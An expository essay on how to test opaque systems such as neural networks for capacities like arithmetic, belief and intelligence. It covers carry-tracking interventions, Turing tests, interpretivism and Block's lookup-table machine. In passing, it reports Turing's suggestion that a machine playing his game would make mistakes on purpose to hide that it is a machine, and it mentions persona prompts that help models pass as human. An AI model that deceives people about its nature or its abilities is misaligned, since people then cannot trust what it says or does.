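# How to test whether an opaque system has a capacity: behavioural, internal and counterfactual evidence

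## Capacities and the three kinds of evidence for them

An opaque system is one whose behaviour people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow. Animals, infants and neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence, are all opaque in this sense. Testing such a system for a capacity means using indirect evidence to find out whether it can do a certain thing, such as add, reason or hold a belief. Philosophers and scientists have never agreed on which evidence counts. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of machine thinking that considers only what the machine writes. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that no amount of success on such tests could settle whether a machine thinks. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) argue that the dispute is less hypothetical than it was because language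 models, which are neural networks that produce text, now pass Turing's test and many others like it, and because researchers have tools for examining and altering what goes on inside them.

Behavioural evidence comes from a system's inputs and outputs alone. Internal evidence comes from observing the states and processes between input and output. Counterfactual evidence concerns what would happen if the input or an internal state were different.

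### Why a single success or failure settles little

A capacity is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it is doing it now. A calculator in a drawer can add. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way when certain conditions arise, and it can also lie dormant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives fragility and solubility as examples. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* describes a vase that stays fragile in bubblewrap, but its fragility is hardly an ability, and neither is a person's tendency to get angry when provoked. A system can also have a capacity that it is not disposed to exercise. A language model trained to decline arithmetic questions will refuse them but may well be able to answer them. The philosopher Ned Block uses this difference between disposition and capacity in discussing behavioural definitions of intelligence.

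Performance is what a system does on a particular occasion or test, and competence is the underlying capacity, which performance may reveal or hide. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the difference with an imagined expert who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He gets some wrong in poor light, but he still has the skill. Someone without the skill may get them right by luck, by having already seen these vases with their labels, or by sorting them by wear when the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Sorting by wear is a shortcut, a way to get right answers without using the capacity under test. In their language model example, a user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly, but it would have given the same answer for 20 + 20.

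More trials rule out luck as the explanation for a system's success, but not memorised answers or a shortcut that happens to work every time. For this reason, Harding and Sharadin do not accept reliable success alone as proof of a capability, which they define roughly as what a model would reliably succeed at if it tried.

### Two adding devices

Suppose two sealed boxes each accept a pair of numbers from 00 to 99 and display the sum. One box contains a table of 10,000 entries, one for each ordered pair, and displays the entry for the pair it is given. The other adds digit by digit. Given 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5 and stores the 1 as a carry. Then it adds 4, 3 and the stored 1 to get 8, and displays 85, as the first box does.

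An examiner who has only the keys and the display can type in all 10,000 pairs. If both boxes work perfectly and take the same time, the examiner gets two identical lists of results. These lists are good evidence that each box can supply the sum of any two numbers in the range, but they give no evidence about how either box produces it.

Mistakes can be more informative. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave language models sums of up to 100 digits and found that many of the wrong answers fell into two classes. In a misalignment error, the answer fits a sum in which one number has been shifted by a few places. In a "close carry" error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Among three models from 2025, the two classes covered 92.4 per cent of the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9 per cent of those of Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9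 per cent of those of GPT-5. These look like the errors of a system that works column by column. The inference would be riskier with the two boxes, because a clerk who forgot to carry while filling in the table would leave the same errors in its entries.

Three-digit sums are a better test, provided that the boxes accept them. For 147 + 238, the carrying device repeats its routine for one more column and displays 385, while the table has no entry. A case study in *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) applied this kind of test to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. GPT-3 correctly answered 99999999 when asked to add 12345678 and 87654321. When the experimenters dropped the last digit of the second number, it gave the same answer, although the correct sum was now 21111110. They guessed that it was reproducing a memorised sum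 that appears often on the internet.

The proviso matters because a box with room for only two digits fails the three-digit test whatever it contains. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny language model on exactly the 10,000 sums of the example. It got 92 per cent of them right and practically no three-digit sums. But it also got only 0.08 per cent of the old sums right when Shintani wrote them with extra zeros, as in 049 + 007. Those numbers lay inside the range, so the unfamiliar layout was enough to ruin the performance. The failure on three-digit sums therefore does not show that the network had stored a table.

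The examiner then opens the boxes. The carrying device has a small register that holds 1 during 47 + 38 and 0 during 41 + 32. The table device has no such register, and in boxes this simple, that difference might be enough to show which one carries. But an internal signal that matches the carry doesn't prove that a device carries. The manufacturer could have added a lamp to the table device, wired only to the keys, that lights whenever the units digits add up to 10 or more. The lamp would match the carry perfectly but play no part in producing the answer.

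A match can also mislead when two quantities change together. Between 41 + 32 and 47 + 38, the carry goes from 0 to 1, but the tens digit of the answer also changes from 7 to 8, so a state that differs between the two sums could be tracking either. To tell which, we can test 38 + 37 = 75, which has a carry and a 7 in the tens place, and 41 + 42 = 83, which has no carry and an 8. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding such states in language models, describes a search for the carry in sums like 57 + 66. The search probably instead found the tens digit of the answer, which always changed together with the carry in the chosen test sums.

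The examiner then holds the carrying device's register at 0 while it works on 47 + 38, and changes nothing else. The device adds 4, 3 and 0 and displays 75, the answer expected from addition without the carry, with the tens digit one lower and the units digit still 5. An answer of 12, or a blank display, would show only that the interference had broken something. In the table device, by contrast, holding the lamp dark leaves the answer at 85. The carrying device's register therefore carries information about the sum, and the device uses it as carrying that information, which is what it takes for an inner state to be a representation.

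### Two senses of "counterfactual test"

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for two different tests, illustrated here by the three-digit sums and the tampering with the register. In the first, a changed-task test, they alter the problem and observe the answer. A popular example is arithmetic in base nine, where 47 + 38 makes 86 because 7 + 8 is one nine plus six. Van Duijn and colleagues report that the performance of language models drops sharply on such variants. Changed-task tests need only the keys and the display, so their results are also behavioural evidence. In the second, an intervention, researchers need access to the system's internals, because they change one inner state, leave the rest alone, and look for the effects.

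Neither test can replace the other. A table with 1,000,000 entries would pass the changed-task test on three-digit sums without carrying. A carrying device built for two columns would display 75 when the examiner zeroed its register, as the intervention requires, but would fail the changed-task test on 147 + 238. From here on, "changed-task test" and "intervention" keep these meanings, and "counterfactual" alone covers both.

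### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units in successive layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant that the network learns along with the weights, and a is the unit's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations differ for every input. An examiner who wants to know how a network handles 47 + 38 therefore looks mainly at activations, and an intervention usually replaces some activations and leaves the weights unchanged.

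Training sets the weights, and no programmer chooses them one by one. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small networks of this kind to add, subtract or do both. At each step the network received 64 fresh problems and gave a probability to every possible digit at each position in the answers. The loss for a digit is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct digit: about 0.11 if p is 0.9, and about 2.3 if p is 0.1. The training program then shifted every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. The procedure contains no rule for carrying, yet 29 of the trained networks made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions. They cannot have stored all the answers in a table, since five-digit addition alone has 10 billion possible questions, the training runs covered much less than 1 per cent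 of them, and the networks have only about 10 million weights.

A language model is a network that takes a list of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or groups of digits, and computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of each token is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary. A separate procedure picks one token, adds it to the list and runs the network again. Suppose that after "47 + 38 =" the token 85 has a score of 6, 75 has a score of 4, 84 has a score of 2, and the other scores are low enough to ignore. The probabilities of these three tokens are then about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the procedure always picks the most likely token, the model answers 85 every time. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, a model with the same weights answers wrongly about one time in eight.

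How text is divided into tokens also affects performance. GPT-5 receives long numbers in groups of three digits, and Bie and colleagues found that it adds these numbers more accurately when their length is a multiple of three.

### Why access to the weights is not enough

Anyone who downloads an open model has all its weights and can record every activation, but these are millions or billions of numbers with no labels to identify a carry. This makes a network harder to interpret than the adding devices, where opening the lid nearly settled the question.

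The small networks that Quirke and colleagues studied show how hard it can be to work out how a system calculates. All the accurate networks that could add performed the same sub-calculations, but which parts performed them varied between networks. Several parts supplied the carry at once, so removing any one of them had little effect. In the networks that also subtracted, most of the parts taken from an adding network served two or three operations. Unlike the schoolbook procedure, the networks write the answer from left to right, so they must produce the first digit before the others. They classify each column as sure to carry, sure not to carry or, when its digits add up to 9, undecided until the columns to its right are known. Quirke and colleagues still worked out much of this. In the four networks they studied most closely, switching only the carry that decided a digit changed that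 digit of the answer and no other.

The same approach has so far not succeeded in a larger model. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights and a public training history. Dalton trained probes, small models that read a piece of information from a network's activations, and they recovered the carry well. Dalton then intervened on 64 pairs of sums in which switching the carry should change one digit of the answer and no other. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of cases at an early stage of the model's later training, and in 12.5 per cent at the end of it. Replacing whole activations at a chosen layer never produced it. The model may not use the carry that the probes read, it may use it in a form too spread out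 for these methods to isolate, or it may not add with carries as people define them, and Dalton does not claim to know which.

### Which evidence is enough, and for which claim

The main views on testing opaque systems differ on this question. It is easy to answer for some claims. 10,000 correct answers establish that a box gives the right sum for every pair of numbers below 100, whether the box is the table or the carrying device. Establishing that a box adds by carrying takes more evidence, and the display of 75 is the most direct support for it. Claims like "it understands addition" or "it believes that the sum is 85" are harder to settle, because people who agree about everything the boxes do and everything inside them may still disagree about those claims.

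*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the two boxes. One system, LOOK-UP, stores a table of how far objects fell in given times. Another, EQUATION, computes the distance from the formula d = 0.5 × g × t², which ignores air resistance. On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right and EQUATION 76 per cent. An imagined Dr Benchmark, who thinks understanding consists at least partly in performance, ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode, who treats performance as only indirect evidence of understanding, prefers EQUATION because its internal structure captures how distance depends on time. More testing may lead them to the same ranking, since LOOK-UP will fail on times missing from its table, but they will still have different reasons for it.

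Both positions leave questions open. If understanding consists in performance, we have to decide how much a finite set of answers shows. EQUATION's good results in a vacuum, for example, could count as understanding falling objects or only objects falling in a vacuum. If understanding consists in inner properties, we have to decide which ones matter, and whether they count when they have no effect. Chen and colleagues mention a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Few people would say that this person understands the law.

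## The view that behaviour is enough

Dr Benchmark thinks that understanding consists at least partly in performance, and many philosophers hold similar views. In its strongest form, the view is that the right pattern of behaviour settles whether a system thinks or believes. The pattern includes potential as well as actual behaviour, such as what the system would say if the questions were different, came in another order or followed up an earlier answer. Defenders of the view can therefore accept every warning about relying on single successes. They can also use internal evidence to predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet. They deny only that a system could behave as a believer would in all these circumstances and still have no beliefs.

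### Turing's replacement for "Can machines think?"

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He thought that answering the question from the ordinary use of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In the version that later became standard, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

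Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this figure is part of his prediction and not the test's pass mark, though it is easily mistaken for it.

Typed messages hide the players' looks and voices, and the interrogator can raise almost any subject. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer comes after about 30 seconds as 105621, which is 100 too low, as if someone had forgotten a carry. Later in the paper, Turing suggests that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

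One objection to the test is that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail. Turing called this objection very strong, but thought it need not trouble us if a machine did pass. Another objection is that a machine might write like a thinker without being conscious. Turing replied that we have only behaviour to go on with other people too, and that we politely assume they think. This is a good reply to someone who has no reason to demand more evidence from a machine than from a stranger, but there may be a reason, since a stranger has a brain like ours and a machine does not. Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with another, so he was not offering a theory of thinking.

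Michael Dummett came closer to a theory, at least for understanding a language. In "What Is a Theory of Meaning? (II)" (1976), he wrote that if a robot behaved in just the ways that are essential to a speaker, we would have as much right to credit it with implicit knowledge of the language as we have with a person, however different its mechanism. Dummett held that understanding must show in use. Children learn what words mean from how other people use them, and speakers check each other's understanding in the same way. Any part of understanding that never showed in use could play no part in communication. However, applying this view requires deciding which behaviour is essential, and that may include more than talk, since someone who understands "bring me the red book" can usually fetch the book as well as talk about it.

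### How interpretivism works

Interpretivism extends this idea from language to the mind. On this view, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that are well explained and predicted by attributing them. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), call it interpretationism and trace it to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson.

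In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett describes a procedure for predicting what something will do. We treat it as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has been able to observe, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then we predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Suppose a man at a bus stop reads a timetable that lists a bus at 8.15. We assume he believes the bus is coming then and wants to catch it, so we predict that he will still be there at 8.14. We can also predict that he will leave if someone tells him the road is closed.

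Dennett argues that attributing beliefs and desires to people picks out a real pattern in their behaviour, and is more than a convenient way of talking about collections of cells. He imagines Martians who can predict all human behaviour from physics and have never heard of beliefs. A Martian and a human overhear a woman on the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to buy wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can make the same prediction only by an immense calculation, and is baffled by the human's success. Dennett concludes that the Martian has missed the pattern, which shows up only when one attributes beliefs and desires.

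His later paper "Real Patterns" (1991) argues that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list. For example, a row of 1,000 squares might alternate ten black squares with ten white ones, except for 50 squares that have the wrong colour. Listing every colour takes 1,000 binary digits. The rule takes only a few digits, and the positions of the exceptions take about 500 more, at ten digits each. The pattern is therefore real despite the exceptions, and it would be real even if nobody had noticed it. Describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires is like stating the rule. Predictions made this way sometimes fail, but they save so much work that the description can still capture a real pattern.

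Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" (1973) deals with a harder case, in which the interpreter does not know a word of the speaker's language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and when. But acceptance depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. If Kurt accepts "Es regnet" one wet afternoon, the sentence may mean that it is raining, or it may mean that the sun is shining, in which case his belief is false.

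Davidson's interpreter begins with the principle of charity, the assumption that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. Kurt and his neighbours accept "Es regnet" mainly when it is raining near them, so the interpreter supposes that rain nearby makes the sentence true. The interpreter then checks this against other sentences that contain the same words. After working out enough meanings, the interpreter can identify Kurt's mistakes. Without the principle of charity, the interpreter could make any translation fit the evidence by attributing odd enough beliefs to Kurt. Even with it, several translations may fit equally well, which W. V. Quine called the indeterminacy of translation.

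Davidson's interpreter hears a speaker's words and also sees the circumstances in which they are spoken, such as rain. In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson objected that typed answers do not show how a machine's words are connected to things in the world. He was objecting to how little behaviour Turing's interrogator observes, not to the use of behaviour as evidence.

Lederman and Mahowald say that a good explanation must make predictions that are accurate enough, cover a wide range of independently specifiable circumstances, and are easy to derive. An apple's "desire to fall" fails because we have no independent way to tell when the apple has the desire. A person's desire for coffee does much better, since it predicts when she will buy a cup and that she will not want another after drinking several. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody can use it to predict whether a friend wants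 coffee. The view does not make belief depend on what an observer happens to think, since an ancient thinker who found the apple's desire a good explanation was mistaken.

### Do language models have beliefs on this view?

Lederman and Mahowald argue that interpretivists have good reason to say that language models have beliefs. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model may answer that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. The model's training and weights explain this answer, but in practice nobody can derive it from them. We can predict most of it immediately by assuming that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. Even if the model invents a detail, such as that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers on every subject contradicted one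 another, interpretivists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

Lederman and Mahowald also argue, without assuming interpretivism, against the view that language models resemble libraries or printing presses, which was developed from the work of the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this view, models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own, so their words must get their meaning from human beings, as the words on a photocopy do. Lederman and Mahowald think that this works for most generated text, even when the sentences are new. New names are harder to explain this way. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction.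 The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody in the training data used it for him.

On a standard theory, a new name refers to someone because the person who introduces it intends it to. If the model has no intentions, somebody else must supply them, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates. The first is the people who rate the model's answers during training, but models without that training seem able to introduce names too. The second is the model's creators, but they could have built the same model only to measure the probability of sentences. The third is the user, but a randomly generated prompt could happen to contain the same request. The fourth is the reader, which Lederman and Mahowald regard as the most promising option. But if a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain, it would not be a word, even though listeners could learn about the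 weather from it.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that language models' use of new names provides some evidence that the models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The strength of this evidence depends on the judgement that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. Someone could deny that the name refers to him and still agree about every word the model produced, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with that response.

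Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the bolder conclusion that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations rather than a theory of belief. For example, when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that answering a question typically involves knowing something, knowing involves believing, and acting involves intending, so a system that really answers questions and makes suggestions also has knowledge, beliefs and intentions. They deny that these everyday descriptions are metaphor or loose talk. Someone who says "it's three o'clock" will retreat to "two minutes past" when challenged, but people who say that ChatGPT answered their question don't usually take it back.

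A critic will reply that we observe only the word "Paris" appearing after the question, and that "it understood" is a conclusion drawn from this. Cappelen and Dever can fairly answer that the two descriptions are compatible, just as a van Gogh is both pigment in oil and a work of art, but this does not show that the richer description is true. Their case is also not purely behavioural. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, set out the eight marks of desire that Cappelen and Dever use. A system needs enough of these marks, but not all. One is a disposition to act in ways that the system believes will bring about what it wants, which behaviour can reveal. Another is a disposition to take pleasure in seeming to get what it wants, which is much harder to establish from outside.

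The philosopher David Chalmers takes a more cautious position that he calls quasi-interpretivism. In "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025), he says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. Interpretivists count quasi-beliefs as beliefs. Others can accept that a model has quasi-beliefs and still hold that real belief requires consciousness or a certain internal structure. Both sides can use the term to describe and predict a model's behaviour, but it leaves open whether the model believes anything or has any experience.

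### What the modern Turing tests found

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Some models received only basic instructions and background information, while others also received a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The experimenters included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were not just guessing. They later repeated the experiment with 205 online recruits and a 15-minute limit. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person.

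| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

A machine indistinguishable from a person would score about 50 per cent. Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its score was not significantly below that, and all three models with the persona prompt passed. They argue that superficial tricks cannot be the whole explanation, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. For anyone who accepts Turing's replacement question, the answer is now yes, at least for short conversations.

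It is less clear that the result is strong evidence about thinking. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can do far more. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. The scores therefore depend heavily on what people expect of machines. Bergen similarly says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

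The result also depends on who takes part. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) notes that the earlier passes came from tests in English with participants in the United States, and reports a pass in Finnish. It also mentions a test among rock climbers, in which the model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about the physical side of climbing. Interpretivists can accept these results because their view does not depend on the interrogator's verdict being right. They care whether attributing beliefs explains the whole pattern of a system's behaviour, and a few minutes of chat is a small sample of that behaviour.

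### One model, many characters

The persona prompt makes it difficult for interpretivists to decide which beliefs are the model's own. The model that plays an introverted 19-year-old can play a retired judge in the next conversation, with different opinions and a different past.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds give a good example in "Role play with large language models" (2023). A user asks a model to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits. A person who played honestly would have had one object in mind throughout.

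An interpretivist can agree that the model had no particular object in mind. Attributing one to it predicts that the repeated reply will name the same object, and the prediction fails. The view ought to give this verdict, which rests on behaviour alone. The model may still have beliefs about other things. For example, its answers about the capital of France may stay the same across many characters. Even if it plays someone who gets the capital wrong, it may give the right answer again when asked to drop the role. Human actors also say things on stage that they don't believe, and we find out what they do believe by talking to them offstage.

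Friedman and Duede explain why such variation matters. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Such acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings. An examiner therefore has to vary the stakes and the evidence and observe what changes. Some philosophers think that a person's beliefs come in fragments that different situations call up, so variation alone does not prove the absence of belief.

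Where opinions really change with the character, interpretivists can attribute them to something smaller than the model. Chalmers argues that a user talks to something tied to a particular conversation, not to the model as a whole. On this account, the 19-year-old and the judge can have conflicting quasi-beliefs without contradiction because they are different subjects running on the same weights. This removes the inconsistency but changes the claim from "the model believes that p" to "this conversation's character believes that p", from which we may be unable to infer anything about the next conversation.

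### Thermostats and ELIZA

Interpretivism also seems to attribute belief too easily. A thermostat switches the heating on when the temperature falls below 20 degrees. We could predict this accurately and easily by saying that the thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it to be warmer. But such predictions cover almost nothing except the switching, and "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees" is just as short and predicts just as well, so talk of belief adds nothing.

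Dennett accepts that there is no sharp line between a thermostat and a believer. In "True Believers" he says that the same simple device could regulate something else, so little ties its state to the temperature of a room. He then imagines giving it more ways to sense the room, more ways to warm it, and more information about the house and the people in it. With each addition, what the device does fits fewer situations, and it becomes more useful to describe it as having beliefs about this house. On this account, belief comes in degrees, and simple things can have a little of it. Lederman and Mahowald accept that consequence, noting that many theories grant beliefs to spiders and fish and that interpretivism does not require a believer to be conscious or intelligent. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness will still find this standard too lenient.

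ELIZA is a more worrying case because it did persuade some people. It spots keywords and turns the user's words into stock replies. Lederman and Mahowald answer that even someone ELIZA fooled for an hour would be wrong to attribute beliefs to it, because an explanation in terms of its stored rules is more accurate and also predicts its blunders. Longer exposure tends to help people recognise that it is a machine. Among the online recruits in Jones and Bergen's experiments, ELIZA passed as human in 27 per cent of the five-minute games and 17 per cent of the 15-minute games, although the two groups were different people.

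This answer works for ELIZA because further questions can expose its mistakes. It would not work for a machine that stored a sensible reply to everything an interrogator could type within the time limit.

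## The view that it matters how the behaviour is produced

Ned Block designed a machine of that kind to show that behaviour can never be enough for intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could respond identically to every possible input even though only one of them is intelligent. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He is arguing against behaviourists, who hold that intelligence consists in actual and potential behaviour. Block first improves their definition as far as he can, so that nobody can answer his objection by revising it slightly.

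### From passing a test to having a capacity

Under the crudest definition, a system is intelligent if and only if it passes Turing's test. This makes the test infallible, so it would be absurd to ask whether a machine that failed because of a power cut was intelligent all the same. Block therefore revises the definition to require a disposition to pass, and a single result is only evidence of that disposition.

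This definition still depends on human judges, who may reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, or accept a mindless one. The secretary of ELIZA's inventor asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Block removes the judges from the definition and requires only that the responses be sensible, whatever the interrogator types. He doubts that anyone can define "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence, but he allows the behaviourist to use the word.

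Philosophers had three standard objections to behaviourism. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what people do depends on several mental states. Someone who wants an ice cream will not take the one she is offered if she thinks it is axle grease, so we cannot define her desire by her behaviour without mentioning her beliefs. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and there could also be perfect actors who show pain without feeling it. The third objection is that paralysed people can be in pain without being disposed to do anything about it.

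Some of this carries over to intelligence. A paralysed person may be intelligent without being disposed to answer questions, and so may a person who has decided to seem stupid. Block deals with these cases by changing "disposition" to "capacity". To a first approximation, a disposition is a set of conditionals of this form:

If input i occurs, the system produces output o.

A capacity also mentions an internal state:

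If the system is in state s and input i occurs, it produces output o.

In a person, the relevant states include wanting to answer sensibly and having working muscles. In a machine, they might include having intact fuses. The paralysed person and the person feigning stupidity both have the capacity, because they would answer sensibly if they were in those states. Pretending to be intelligent doesn't seem to be a problem for the definition. A person can pretend to be in pain, but anything that could pretend to be intelligent whatever it was asked would apparently have to be intelligent.

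The behaviourist's best definition of conversational intelligence is therefore the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs. This definition mentions internal states, which some behaviourists would reject, but Block allows it because he thinks the definition fails anyway.

### The machine that stores every conversation

People could type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, because there are finitely many words. Block imagines a very large team of programmers picking out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always responds sensibly. To keep that party in character, the programmers might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They then record all the chosen strings on tape.

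The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. A more compact version stores a tree with one reply to each possible opening, one reply to each possible answer to that reply, and so on.

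This machine responds sensibly to anything the interrogator can type in an hour, so it has the capacity that the definition requires. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". It only matches strings, and if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He concludes that no capacity for behaviour is sufficient for intelligence.

Block's objection to behaviourism also applies to behaviour other than talk. He imagines eyes that send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such series can occur in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a response to each. A robot built this way could act as intelligently as a person in every situation while only looking up stored responses.

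### The chess player and the radio

A behaviourist may object that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning. Block answers with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and lets one of them move first. Jones copies that move on the other board, waits for the second grandmaster's reply and copies it on the first board. His play is brilliant, but we stop giving him credit for it when we learn how he does it. Our ordinary concept of intelligence therefore already allows for misleading performances.

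A two-way radio also gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end, but it has no capacity of its own to reply, because that person has to hear each question first. Block's machine does have this capacity, because its programmers finished their work before the conversation began. He therefore needs the machine, rather than the radio, to refute the definition.

Block's argument rests on the judgement that searching a list is too simple a process to be thinking. Both examples suggest a different reason why the machine is unintelligent, which is that it passes on other people's thoughts, but Block rejects this explanation in a footnote. An identical machine that came into being by cosmic accident would pass on nobody's thoughts, and it would be just as unintelligent because its processing would be just as elementary. Most people share Block's judgement about searching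 a list, but he admits that he cannot say much about the richer processing that intelligence requires.

### Why Martians can still be intelligent

Psychologism need not be prejudiced against systems that are not built like us. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then find that their minds work quite differently from ours. For example, one species might reason directly with the sentences of its own language, while the other first translates them into a code that makes their logic explicit. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent.

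Block's view does not commit him to that conclusion, because he rules out at least one kind of processing as a source of intelligent behaviour without claiming that only one kind can produce it. An examiner could therefore disqualify an opaque system by looking inside it, for example by finding the tape, but Block's argument does not specify what internal evidence would prove intelligence.

### How large the table would be

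Nobody could build the machine, because there are too many possible conversations. At 200 words a minute, a three-minute conversation contains 600 words. If the speakers choose each word from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000⁶⁰⁰ = 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible strings.

Most of these strings are gibberish, which the table can leave out. English is predictable, so each character adds little information to the ones before it. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, uses a low estimate of one bit per character, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. At five characters a word, 600 words contain 3,000 characters and therefore 3,000 bits, which still leaves 2³⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰⁰, strings. The tree version stores only one reply at each point, so it only has to cover the interrogator's half of the conversation,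 but that half has about 10⁴⁵⁰ versions.

For comparison, *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths. A Planck length is about 10⁻³⁵ metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

Block knew that the table would be too large to build, and put the number of strings in an hour's test at 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. The behaviourist is defining intelligence, and a definition has to be right about every possible case, including those that the laws of physics forbid.

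### Does physics rescue the test?

Shieber works out how long a test such a machine could pass if it had to obey those laws. Suppose its memory holds N bits. Even at one bit per conversation, it can cover only N different conversations, so the conversation cannot contain more than log₂ N bits. Speech at 200 words a minute and five bits a word carries about 16.7 bits a second. The longest test the machine can pass, in seconds, is therefore

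T = log₂ N / 16.7

Shieber imagines the universe filled with memory, at one bit per cubic Planck length. This gives about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits, and log₂ of that is about 610, so the limit T is 36.6 seconds. A larger universe would hardly help, because each additional second requires about 100,000 times as much memory. A machine of that size would also need billions of years to fetch a reply from its far edge. If signals travelling at the speed of light must arrive in time, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre, it is 5.6 seconds.

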